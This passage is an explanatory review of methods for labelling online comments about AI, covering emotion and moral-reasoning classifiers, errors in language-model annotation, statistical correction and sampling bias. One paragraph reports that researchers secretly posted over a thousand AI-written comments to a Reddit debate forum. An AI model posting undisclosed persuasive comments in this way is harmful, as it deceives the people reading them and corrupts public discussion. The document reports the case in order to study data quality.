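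Classifiers trained on these labels did better on some concerns than others. The best model had an F1 score of 0.62 for care but only 0.37 for proportionality, the concern closest to the complaint that a company gets rich while a child dies. Performance also fell when the training and test data came from different platforms. A model trained and tested on tweets scored 0.75 for care, while one trained on Reddit comments scored 0.53 on the same kind of tweets. A classifier trained on arguments about marriages and elections may therefore do badly on comments about chatbots.

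Explicit verdicts are much easier to extract. *Morality in The Mundane* used simple text patterns to find the verdict codes on r/AmITheAsshole, and a check of 500 examples found about 5% false positives and 6% false negatives. To study reasons, the researchers trained a program to predict each comment's verdict, extracted the words it relied on most, such as "low empathy", and grouped them by meaning. The groups show which words go with which verdicts, but a word that helps predict blame isn't necessarily the commenter's reason for blaming someone.

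The comments were also unusual, because the researchers selected ones with scores above 100, written by users whose earlier verdicts had won the most votes. They used only direct replies to a post, because other replies may contain no judgement. This avoids missing context but leaves out exchanges in which someone asks "why?" and gets an answer.

*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) has a language model answer four yes-or-no questions about each comment, covering harm, intent, empathy and apology, instead of using philosophical categories. These features are easier to check than a whole style of reasoning, but they don't remove the ambiguity. The invented comment clearly mentions harm. It also mentions an apology, but only to mock it, so a coder who recorded "apology: yes" would need some way to show that the commenter considered the apology worthless.

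### Filling in the missing reasons

Koçak, Puranam and Truong try to recover the reasons that speakers leave out. Their study of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast was first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, which can be facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or evaluations. Working independently, two language models reconstruct each argument from a summary of what the guest said. A third model compares their versions and produces the final one.

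Speakers left at least one premise unstated in their arguments for 76% of the conclusions. They usually stated their facts and forecasts, but left 42.5% of their evaluations implicit. This makes it harder to sort comments by moral reasoning, because evaluations distinguish an appeal to rights from an appeal to consequences. Online comments may leave even more unstated, since these speakers were guests in conversations that typically last two or three hours, with a host who asks them to explain themselves.

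The method would find three stated facts in the invented comment: the company is making money, the child is dead and the bot has apologised. To get from these facts to "shut it down", a model would have to add a premise. It could add that more children will die, which makes the argument about consequences, or that nobody should profit from a child's death, which makes it about duty or rights. Both premises produce a coherent argument, so coherence can't show which one the commenter had in mind.

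Two doctoral students tested the method by reconstructing the arguments in 30 summaries and then reviewing the models' versions. They accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. This is good evidence that the models rarely made things up, but accepting a plausible reconstruction is easier than producing the same one independently. One student noted that a conclusion in their own version appeared in the models' version as a premise for a different conclusion, and considered both versions reasonable.

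Koçak and colleagues' results suggest that podcast guests mostly disagree about what AI will do. The researchers looked for the underlying points on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. For existential risk, 40.1% of these points were about causes, 25.7% were forecasts, and only 11.1% were about values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI under control. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI and human relationships, although the sample was too small to be sure.

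### Do opponents of AI weigh consequences at all?

People can argue about consequences even when no consequence would change their minds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, tests this in four studies. In the first, they found that American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 moralised AI about as much as they did vaccines and genetically modified food.

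They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% were opposed, depending on the use. Most opponents gave answers that suggest a moral conviction. They said that their view wouldn't change if the benefits grew and the risks shrank, that the amount of use made no difference to how wrong it was, and that it would be wrong everywhere. People who opposed one use for moral reasons also tended to oppose others, which suggests a general attitude to AI.

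However, these opponents typically explained themselves in practical terms. Someone might write that AI wastes electricity or makes mistakes, and a coder would reasonably label the comment as reasoning from consequences. The label would be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the writer would accept an efficient and accurate AI.

The moral answers also predicted behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days for a task in which using AI could benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. This makes it less likely that they were only posturing in the survey.

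In Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), a talk announcement, Inzlicht argues from these studies that moralisation makes people ignore evidence and "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict". That is fair criticism of someone who keeps citing errors that AI no longer makes, but much less fair to someone who objects that a company trained its model on artists' work without permission. Better performance isn't evidence that the artists consented, so this person has no reason to change their mind when the model improves. According to Inzlicht, a later essay by Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that opposition based on duty could be reasonable, but questions whether it is in the case of AI.

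It is also hard to know what people mean when they say that no benefit would change their view. Some may not believe in the safe and useful AI they were asked to imagine, while others may be showing how strongly they feel.

Other surveys try to measure principled opposition directly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries whether they agreed with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. The researchers treat agreement as principled opposition, separate from worries about civilian deaths or escalation. But someone could call these weapons morally unacceptable because they expect the weapons to kill civilians. A better way to separate the two reasons would be to ask whether people would still object if the weapons killed fewer civilians than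 human soldiers do.

Many people do respond to consequences. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about automating 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automating about 30% of the occupations today, but 58% if AI became better and cheaper than a human. According to the abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Friis and Riley distinguish concerns about performance, which fade as AI improves, from objections of principle, which don't.

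Even so, some of the remaining opposition may not be based on principle. Someone who fears mass unemployment is worried about a consequence, and would have more reason to object if AI became cheaper and more capable.

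## Can emotion be read from a comment?

Tone seems easier to label than reasoning, because a comment can be furious without giving a reason. Programs identify tone fairly well when the wording is explicit, but they are much worse at identifying what the writer felt. An angry comment about AI may come from someone who likes AI and wants more of it.

### Three ways to label one sarcastic comment

Most readers would probably take the comment "Great, my bank has replaced its staff with a chatbot" as sarcasm, but a customer who hates queuing might mean it.

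The simplest method is a word list, which gives each word a fixed score. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, had ten people rate over 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 to +4 without any context, and kept about 7,500. "Great" scores 3.1, "good" 1.9 and "sucks" −1.5. VADER adds up the scores in a comment, adjusts them using five rules for things like negation, capital letters and exclamation marks, and converts the total, x, to a number between −1 and 1:

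compound score = x ÷ √(x² + 15)

Researchers typically count a compound score of 0.05 or more as positive and −0.05 or less as negative, according to ecosyste.ms' *vadersentiment*, a copy of the tool's documentation. In the bank comment, only "great" has a score, so x is 3.1 and the compound score is about 0.62, clearly positive. Exclamation marks would raise it further. Even "Great, the new chatbot sucks" scores 0.38, because the 3.1 for "great" outweighs the −1.5 for "sucks".

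Hutto and Gilbert reported that VADER matched the average rating of 20 people on tweets with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual people. On the comments about mistreated robots, VADER's F1 score was only 0.59.

The second method is a classifier that learns from comments people have already labelled. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) provides a popular training set of 58,009 Reddit comments posted between 2005 and January 2019, labelled with 27 emotions and "neutral". Three or five people read each comment and could choose several emotions, but they didn't see the thread or the name of the forum.

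A classifier trained on GoEmotions takes the whole sentence as input, so it can learn that "great" is often not praise when it comes before bad news. But GoEmotions has no category for sarcasm, and "great" is the word most typical of comments labelled "admiration". The classifier might therefore label the bank comment "admiration", or "annoyance" if it was trained on enough similar jokes.

Demszky and colleagues' own classifier had an average F1 score of 0.46. It did best on emotions that people express in standard words, such as gratitude (0.86), which can be identified from the word "thanks". It scored 0.60 for fear, 0.34 for annoyance and 0.28 for disappointment.

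The third method is to describe the categories to a general-purpose language model and ask it to apply them. Current models would probably recognise the sarcasm in the bank comment, but their label would depend on the instructions. The prompt in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) instructed the model to rely on explicit evidence and to label jokes as neutral unless the writer clearly reported a good or bad experience. A model following that rule would probably label the bank comment neutral, whereas a model asked for the implied tone would probably label it negative.

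### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

The bank comment might come from a cashier who is afraid of losing her job but expresses mock delight, which a coder perceives as annoyance. A researcher could record any one of these emotions accurately and still be wrong about the other two.

The people who labelled GoEmotions tried to identify the emotions each writer expressed, but they could record only what they perceived. A classifier trained on their labels therefore predicts how those 82 people, all native English speakers from India, would interpret a comment.

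Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well readers' emotion labels match writers' own. In the study, 123 American social media users uploaded a total of 729 of their own posts and labelled them with the GoEmotions categories. Six other people and five language models then labelled each post.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
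| Readers of the writer's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers who differed in at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The language models identified more of the emotions that writers reported than the human readers did. But when the models identified an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than readers who resembled the writer.

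These scores are low partly because the test is strict. If a reader chose "joy" when the writer had chosen "excitement", that counted as an error. The language models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

No model can reliably recover what a writer leaves out. One person introduced their pet dove, added a smiley, and labeled the post with love, excitement and optimism, though the words state none of these. Many writers chose "neutral" for posts that contained emotional language, so such language isn't always a sign of strong feeling. Many of the posts that readers misjudged came from Reddit discussions, and the readers couldn't see the rest of the conversation.

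Li and colleagues asked writers which emotions their posts expressed, so even the writers' own labels don't quite measure what they felt. The cashier could be afraid and still honestly leave fear out of her labels if her comment didn't express it.

### Whom or what is the anger aimed at?

All these invented comments have a negative tone, but only the last clearly opposes AI.

| Comment | Target | Stance on AI |
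|---|---|---|
| "They doubled the price and told nobody. Crooks." | A company | Unclear |
| "It's been down all morning and I have work to do!" | An outage | Probably in favour |
| "You didn't even read the article, you clown." | Another commenter | Unclear |
| "I'm so sick of people whining about AI art." | Critics of AI | In favour |
| "Nobody asked for this rubbish. Ban it." | AI | Against |

The #keep4o protest is a real example of the same problem. Many of its posts were angry because the writers wanted an AI model back.

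Some emotion categories also mix feeling with stance. GoEmotions defines "approval" as having or expressing a favourable opinion, but doesn't record what the opinion is about. The words most typical of the category include "agree", "yes" and "agreed". A classifier could therefore label "Agreed, this will end badly" as approval, although the writer is only agreeing with another commenter's pessimism.

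This makes *Moral Decision-making with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) hard to interpret. The study trained a classifier on GoEmotions and applied it to 20,604 comments from 15 AI subreddits. Its findings rest on the 270 comments (1.3%) that were directly about moral decisions. Approval and curiosity were the most common emotions in these comments, followed by disapproval and fear. Commenters generally accepted AI that helps people make moral decisions. Most comments about fully automated decisions expressed disapproval, and some people feared that AI would take over much executive decision-making.

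Approval in a comment could be for AI or for the previous comment. Curiosity doesn't indicate support for either side. *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025) counts 12 positive GoEmotions categories, 11 negative ones and four with no clear tone, including curiosity.

The labels may also be wrong too often to support a ranking. In Demszky and colleagues' test, precision was 0.26 for approval, 0.29 for disapproval, 0.40 for curiosity and 0.46 for fear. If the classifier in the moral decisions study had similar precision, about three-quarters of its approval labels would be wrong. The contrast between assistance and full automation is plausible. With only 270 comments, people could check the labels by hand and add a separate label for what each writer approves of.

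### Does noticing AI make commenters negative?

Ugur and Bayram (2026), in *Psychological decoupling in responses to AI*, analysed 2,326,781 comments on popular YouTube videos. They found that 67.1% of comments showing "AI perception" were negative, compared with 29.9% of other comments. The result depends heavily on what counts as AI perception, which they divided into six categories, so it may not show that people react badly when they notice AI.

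| Category | What the comment describes | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic style | Mechanical, unnatural or non-human communication | 78.4% |
| Lack of authenticity | Insincerity, falseness or no genuine human presence | 75.3% |
| Uncanny valley | Discomfort at something almost human | 72.8% |
| Automation | Mechanised or algorithmic production | 71.9% |
| Artificiality | Artificial or synthetic qualities | 61.3% |
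| Scriptedness | Formulaic, repetitive or planned communication | 42.2% |

Overlapping word lists could have created such a link, for example if "fake" counted towards both AI perception and negative tone. But Ugur and Bayram didn't rely on simple word lists for either variable. For AI perception, they used a small language model, Gemma 3, to make preliminary labels, then trained a classifier to label the full corpus. They used a separate classifier for tone.

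The overlap comes from how the categories are defined. A comment that expresses discomfort at an almost-human face is already negative, and one that calls a video insincere usually is too, so for these categories the study partly measures how often complaints are negative.

Some of the complaints may not be about AI, because Ugur and Bayram also searched for discussions of sponsorship and influencers' authenticity. "This is so scripted" could therefore count as AI perception even when the commenter is complaining about a person reading an advertisement.

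The comparison group is also very small and probably unusual. The classifier found AI perception in 98.1% of comments, leaving 43,727 without it. If 5% of the positive labels were wrong, about 114,000 comments would be in the wrong group, more than twice the size of the comparison group.

The tone labels had no neutral option either. A plain observation such as "The voice is AI" had to count as positive or negative.

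The automation and artificiality categories provide the fairest evidence, because a commenter can notice either quality without disliking it. Comments in both categories were much more negative than those in the comparison group, so people may dislike videos they think a machine made. But the 37-point gap is a poor estimate of how much they dislike them. A better test would compare comments under the same video, label only explicit statements that something is AI-made, and allow tone to be labeled neutral.

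Ugur and Bayram also found that few commenters mentioned trust (0.75% of comments with AI perception and 0.53% of the others) or buying anything (under 0.4%). They call the contrast between frequent negative emotion and rare talk of trust or buying "expressive decoupling". Part of this contrast comes from the method, since every comment had to be classified as positive or negative in tone, but only explicit mentions of trust or buying counted.

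The pattern changes in relative terms, with talk of buying about nine times as common in comments with AI perception as in the others, and negative tone only 2.2 times as common. The ninefold figure is very uncertain because the comparison group contained only 18 comments about buying.

### Fear of AI or dissatisfaction with ChatGPT?

Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected 668,063 posts, dated October 2022 to December 2025, from 20 Reddit forums about chatbots and their makers. Among posts about OpenAI's models, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The neutral share fell from about 45% to 33%, and the positive share barely changed.

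This trend mostly tracks satisfaction with a product, though a newspaper could easily present it as growing fear of AI. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call their measure sentiment but define it as the author's stance towards the system named in the post. The trend leaves out posts that predict disaster from AI without naming a product or company. A post such as "GPT-5 does my job better than I do, and I'm terrified" might count as positive because it praises the model.

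Opinions of Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the share of negative posts fell from 49% to 27%, while the positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35%. If general fear of AI had caused the rise in negative posts about OpenAI, negative posts about Anthropic should have risen too. Google's negative share did rise, by about 15 points, so some broader disappointment may have affected both Google and OpenAI.

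Large changes also coincided with new models. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared periods of equal length before and after each release. The negative share for OpenAI rose by 10.3 points after GPT-5, when users complained about removed features, forced upgrades and disrupted work. It fell by 4.3 points after GPT-5.1. The negative share for Anthropic fell by 10.5 points after Claude 4, when the company's coding tool, Claude Code, became widely available.

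Some people were angry because they couldn't use AI as much as they wanted. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the negative share of posts about its models rose by 16 points, largely because heavy demand for R1 caused errors and downtime. The number of posts rose from 119 in the 25 days before the release to 2,253 in the 25 days after. After GPT-4o's launch in 2024, the share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 percentage points. Many of the writers asked why they couldn't yet use the voice and video features that OpenAI had demonstrated.

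The 46% figure may be somewhat too high. In a test on 150 posts, the language model labelled 51 as negative, compared with 42 for the majority of three human coders (the next section covers how to correct for such errors). A constant error wouldn't explain the rise, but a change in who posts might. Once a chatbot is no longer new, satisfied users have less reason to post about it, while people with complaints still have a reason to post.

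Posts in customer forums can also be more negative than posts elsewhere. In forums devoted to Anthropic and its chatbot, Claude, 36.7% of posts about the company's models were negative, compared with 28.7% in other places.

### Labelling the target and asking the writer

Researchers could separate fear of AI from dissatisfaction with a product by labelling the target of each negative post. Possible targets include the price, an outage, the quality of the answers, the company's conduct and AI's effects on society. If only complaints about price, outages and answer quality increased, the rise in negative posts about OpenAI would reflect dissatisfaction with its products. Coders would need a separate label for stance on AI, with an "unclear" option. They would then label the bank comment as negative in tone, probably aimed at the bank, and unclear in its stance on AI.

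Rahimzadeh and colleagues sort posts by theme, including prices, outages and ethical concerns. But they asked their language model to look for how people "perceive and use" chatbots. That wording favours themes about using chatbots over themes about how chatbots affect people who don't use them.

Allowing more than one emotion label per comment would also help. Someone who writes "It did my week's work in ten minutes and I feel sick" is impressed as well as frightened, and a single negative label would miss that they are impressed. Separate labels would show whether annoyance had risen while fear stayed the same. GoEmotions allows several emotions per comment, although 83% of its comments received only one. Labels for fear would still need to record what the person is afraid of, because people can fear losing access to a chatbot as well as what AI might do.

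The most direct check is to ask the commenters. Researchers could adapt Li and colleagues' method by contacting people soon after they post about AI and asking what they felt, whom they were angry with, whether they were being sarcastic and whether they want AI restricted.

Li and colleagues describe two studies that did parts of this. Oprea and Magdy compared the sarcasm writers intended with the sarcasm readers perceived, and Joseph and colleagues compared the political stances readers inferred from posts with the same users' survey answers.

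Writers may forget how they felt when they wrote a comment, or prefer a more respectable explanation for it. Those who agree to discuss an angry comment may also be calmer than those who ignore the request. Their answers would therefore be more useful for testing the labels than for estimating how commenters feel in general.

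## Do labelled comments show what the public thinks?

Researchers who label comments about AI often want to draw conclusions about the public. Those conclusions may be wrong because the labels are inaccurate or because people who comment differ from people who don't. Researchers have good methods for correcting inaccurate labels, but these methods don't correct for who chose to comment. A study can therefore describe a set of comments almost perfectly and still be wrong about the public.

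### How many posts did the Weibo classifier miss?

Lai and colleagues filtered Weibo posts with a classifier that had a precision of 0.710 and a recall of 0.795. It flagged 203,657 of the 595,403 posts, and a language model then kept 152,485 of these. That number is plausible, because at that precision about 144,600 of the flagged posts would be relevant.

The language model could remove irrelevant posts, but it never saw the relevant ones that the classifier had rejected. If the 152,485 posts are 79.5% of all the relevant ones, the total is:

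152,485 ÷ 0.795 ≈ 191,800

About 39,000 relevant posts are therefore missing, but the true number could be quite different because the researchers measured recall on only 280 labelled posts. Their published rates imply that 83 of these were relevant and the classifier found 66. With so few posts, the true recall could plausibly be from 70% to 87%, which would mean 23,000 to 65,000 missing posts. The researchers also chose the labelled posts only partly at random, so the classifier may do better or worse on ordinary posts.

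Posts missed by the classifier distort the topic shares only if it misses a larger proportion of posts on some topics than on others. If it missed a fifth of the posts on every topic, each topic's share would stay the same. But it may detect some topics more easily. A post that mentions unemployment contains an obvious clue that it is about society, while one that says only "someone copied my aunt's voice" does not.

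A moderate imbalance in the missing posts could change the ranking. Misinformation and deepfakes came fourth, with 13.4% of posts, behind human–AI futures in second (15.1%) and content creation in third (14.4%). If misinformation and deepfakes made up 26.7% of the missing posts, twice their share of the others, their true share would be 16.1%, probably enough for second place.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their screening may have covered some topics better than others. They could check this by labelling a random sample of the rejected posts. If 39,000 of the roughly 392,000 rejected posts were relevant, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 relevant ones, enough to show whether any large topic was badly under-represented.

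### How errors hide or create differences

Most comment studies compare groups of comments, such as those from two forums or two years. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random labelling errors, which make real associations look weaker, from systematic errors, which push results in one direction.

Systematic labelling errors can be very large. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small language models on tweets that people had labelled. According to the human labels, 67.5% of 280 tweets about abortion opposed it. One model labelled 27.9% as opposed and the other two each labelled 43.9%, because they labelled many of the opposing tweets as neutral. Rewording the instructions raised the best estimate only to 53.9%.

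A correct total can also hide many errors. One of the models, Zephyr, estimated that 43.0% of another set of tweets were hate speech, which was exactly right. But it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors happened to cancel out. They would not cancel out in a forum with much more or less hate speech:

labelled share = true share × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

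Suppose 20% of comments on one forum and 60% on another are hate speech. With its error rates, Zephyr would label about 33% and 51% as hate speech, so the 40-point difference would shrink to 18 points.

Labelling errors can also make two groups look different when they aren't. Suppose a fifth of the comments in each of two forums blame the AI, but people in the first forum write plainly and people in the second are sarcastic. A model that detects 90% of the plain accusations and 50% of the sarcastic ones would label 18% of comments in the first forum as blaming the AI, and 10% in the second. A researcher might then look for a reason why people in the second forum are more forgiving, even though they blame the AI just as often.

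Kotte's models are small and old, so current ones should make fewer errors. But the same arithmetic applies to any coder, including a person.

### Does the choice of model change the conclusion?

A researcher who uses a language model can reasonably choose among many models and prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often those choices lead to a wrong conclusion. The name comes from "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until a result looks statistically significant.

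Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 language models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, compared with 62.5% for conclusions drawn at random. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels showed no significant difference in 32% of cases and a difference in the opposite direction in another 4%.

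A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. If the researcher reported only that combination, readers would have no way to tell.

The 31% figure may exaggerate the risk today. The models are from the GPT-4o generation, and a tiny change in an estimate can move it across the threshold for significance. Baumann and colleagues also treat the human labels as free of error, although labels from a second team of people would probably have changed some conclusions too. But even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size was wrong by about 40% on average.

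Other evidence suggests that these choices matter. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes a comparison covering 14 published studies, in which language models agreed with one another only moderately and switching models sometimes changed whether a result was significant. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that labels changed between prompts with the same meaning, and that taking a majority vote across prompts only partly solved the problem.

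Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, are much more positive about using language models to label text. The three researchers independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, following the same written instructions as 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Paid online workers agreed with the researchers less often.

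People and models tended to disagree about the same texts, and clearer instructions increased agreement. This suggests that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts or vague rules. GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow, but the main results held for three studies with their original codebooks.

Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between how much human coders agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions. This may be because they had removed texts on which the coders disagreed, which left fewer of the ambiguous texts that Nakamura and colleagues consider the main problem.

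Another possible source of error in studies of comments about AI is that the model labelling the comments may come from a company they criticise. Wu used an OpenAI model to label the #keep4o posts, though there is no particular sign that this biased the labels.

### Correcting estimates with a random sample

Researchers can correct for a model's errors without knowing what causes them. The model labels every comment, and people label a random sample of them. Researchers compare the two sets of labels to see how far the model's errors shift the estimate, then remove that shift. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced one version of this method, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced another, called design-based supervised learning.

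Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments and marks 3,000 of them (30%) as blaming the AI. People label 100 of these comments, chosen at random. The model marked 33 of the 100, but people mark only 25, so the model's figure is 8 percentage points too high in the sample. Subtracting 8 points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 22%.

The model marked 33% of the sample as blaming the AI but only 30% of all the comments, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many such comments. The corrected estimate takes this into account, unlike the 25% from the hand labels. If people and the model disagreed about only 10 of the 100 sampled comments, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 8.5 for the hand labels alone.

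To compare groups or study trends, researchers correct each comment's label, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

corrected label = model's label + (person's label − model's label) ÷ chance of selection

The correction applies only to comments that a person has labelled, and the others keep the model's label. In the example, each comment had a 1 in 100 chance of selection. If the model marked a selected comment yes (1) and a person marked it no (0), its corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.01, or −99. This number makes no sense for a single comment, but it makes up for similar errors among the comments that nobody checked, so the averages are correct.

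Design-based supervised learning adds a step before the correction. Researchers train a second program on the hand-labelled comments to predict the label a person would give, using the model's label and other information such as the forum. They then correct these predictions instead of the model's original labels. They split the data so that the program never predicts the label of a comment it was trained on.

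Researchers can check difficult comments more often than easy ones, but every comment must have a known, nonzero chance of being checked. The method then works even if the model's labels are badly biased, as long as enough comments are labelled by hand. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but without the correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

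Correcting an estimate with a small hand-labelled sample doesn't always make it more accurate, because the sample has its own random error. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections greatly reduced false discoveries but also caused researchers to miss many more real differences. On average, using 1,000 hand-labelled texts alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that included a language model.

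Correction looks more useful with newer models. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They asked each model for the probability of every category, which preserves more information than a single label. After correction by design-based supervised learning, typical errors were 8% to 21% smaller than with the same number of hand labels alone.

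However, the uncorrected probabilities usually gave even smaller errors for the comments and the protest reports. For the news sentences, correction reduced the typical error of Qwen's probabilities from 16.8 to 11.3 percentage points. Researchers need some hand labels to tell whether correction will help. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many they need, and warns that treating a model's labels as if people had made them leads to samples that are too small.

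The same correction applies to the Reddit posts about OpenAI's models. A language model labelled 46% of them negative in late 2025. In the test on 150 posts, the model's negative share was 6 points higher than the human coders'. If those 150 were a random sample of the posts behind the 46% figure, the corrected share would be about 40%. Correcting the trend since 2022 would require a separate sample from each period, because the model may have made different errors on older posts.

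All these corrections rely on the human labels being correct. Nakamura and colleagues object that an ambiguous comment may have no single correct label. They suggest using disagreement between models to find such comments, then reporting a range of results that covers the different readings. Coders often disagree about reasoning styles, so a range would reflect the uncertainty there better than a precise percentage.

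### Counting posts and counting people

Labelled comments can't show what people who didn't comment think, even if every label is correct. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are upset about a change and are 20 times as likely as other users to post about it. About 69% of the people who post will be upset. Collecting ten times as many posts wouldn't fix this, because upset users would still be overrepresented.

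Some people also post much more than others. Lai's 1,482 #keep4o posts came from 381 accounts, an average of 3.9 each, and Wu's 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, or 9.9 each. In Lai's corpus, 208 accounts posted only once, while the ten most active wrote 416 posts, including 79 from one account. Those ten accounts therefore had twice as much influence on the percentages as the 208 that posted once, which made up more than half of all participants.

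Lai counted 402 posts, about 27% of the total, as expressing attachment. In principle, these could have come from as few as ten accounts or from all 381, so the percentage doesn't show whether a small group of users was very attached or almost everyone in the movement felt some attachment.

Researchers can estimate how much this concentration matters by calculating an effective number of accounts:

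effective number = (total posts)² ÷ (sum of each account's posts squared)

Lai's published averages imply that, if each account expressed the same view in all its posts, the 1,482 posts would be about as informative as one post each from 73 people. The real number is probably higher, since people don't repeat themselves exactly, but it is likely well below 1,482.

Lai and Wu could also report the share of accounts that expressed each opinion at least once, although people who post often have more chances to express any given opinion. Giving each account equal weight avoids that problem. Even then, one person can have several accounts, and Lai kept posts from organisations and automated accounts. View counts are no better as a measure of support. Wu's posts had 58.4 million views, but the same person may have seen many of them, and some viewers surely disagreed.

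The languages that researchers include can also change the result. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) found that 78.4% of Japanese posts about the model's removal described it in terms of attachment, compared with 38.2% of English ones. This may reflect a difference in culture or in who posts on X in each country. Either way, an English-only study such as Lai's can't represent all the users who protested.

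### Which comments can researchers see?

Researchers can collect only posts that are still online and that a platform's search tool returns. Wu notes that the #keep4o corpus lacks deleted posts and those from protected or deactivated accounts. People are especially likely to delete posts that embarrass them or attract abuse, so the missing posts aren't a random sample. The OpenAI employee who posted that they hoped GPT-4o would die soon later deleted the post, and its wording survives because other people had copied it.

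Moderators remove comments too. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of AI consciousness, so readers can't infer what members believe from their silence on the subject there. Government censorship makes silence on Weibo similarly hard to interpret.

Ranking can bias a sample of comments even when nobody deletes any. Platforms tend to show popular comments first, which brings them more likes and replies, and later commenters respond to what they have seen. Researchers who study only the highest-ranked comments learn what was popular on the platform, but a comment may be popular because it is funny, even if few people would endorse it in a survey.

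Twitter (now X) posts have been harder for researchers to obtain since 2023, when the company closed the programme that let approved academics search its archive for free. Researchers can still collect posts, and Lai used X's official search tool to gather them for the nine days of #keep4o. But showing how ordinary users talk about AI would take large samples that cover many years and aren't limited to a hashtag, and these are expensive to collect now that access is paid. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, but only for research on systemic risks in the EU, so a study of whether people pity robots might not qualify.

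Such restrictions can influence which questions researchers ask. A hashtag is easy to search for, but the search mostly finds people who support a campaign.

### Comments written by machines

Some comments don't express a person's opinion, because a program wrote them. In 2025, moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there. Anyone collecting the forum's comments to study human opinion would have included the AI-written ones.

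There doesn't seem to be a reliable current estimate of how many comments about AI are machine-written, and errors by detection programs make the share hard to measure. Suppose machines wrote 5% of the comments in a forum, and a detector catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the comments by people. The detector would flag nearly 9% of all comments, and people would have written more than half of those. Removing every flagged comment would also remove comments by people whose style resembles a chatbot's.

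Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, shows what such comments can look like. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents. Nearly half of the comments (47.9%) were greetings, promotion, replies that added nothing or other comments with little substance. The most active 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments.

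Fear was the most common non-neutral emotion on Moltbook, at 42.6% of the emotional content. Agents also expressed distress about their own existence, which Dube and colleagues attribute to their training on human writing. If similar agents posted on Reddit, researchers studying public fear of AI could count their comments as human anxiety. Data from Moltbook can't show how often this happens, because the site was built for agents.

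A machine-written comment may still express a person's view. Someone may ask a chatbot to translate a complaint or correct its grammar, and deleting such comments would exclude people who write less confidently. But the wording would be less useful as evidence of the person's emotions or reasoning style, because the chatbot may have added the angry tone or the argument.

### Quoting people who can be traced

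People can reveal things in public comments that they never expected to see in a research paper. Those who protested against GPT-4o's removal, for example, wrote about loneliness and love for a chatbot, which could expose them to ridicule. Removing a username gives little protection if a reader can find the account by searching for the quotation.

Lai quoted posts word for word but hid or partly masked the usernames of private individuals. The university's ethics board had approved the study. Wu quoted no individual user's post from the corpus and published only totals. If reviewers need to check the results, Wu plans to give them restricted access to data without identifying details.

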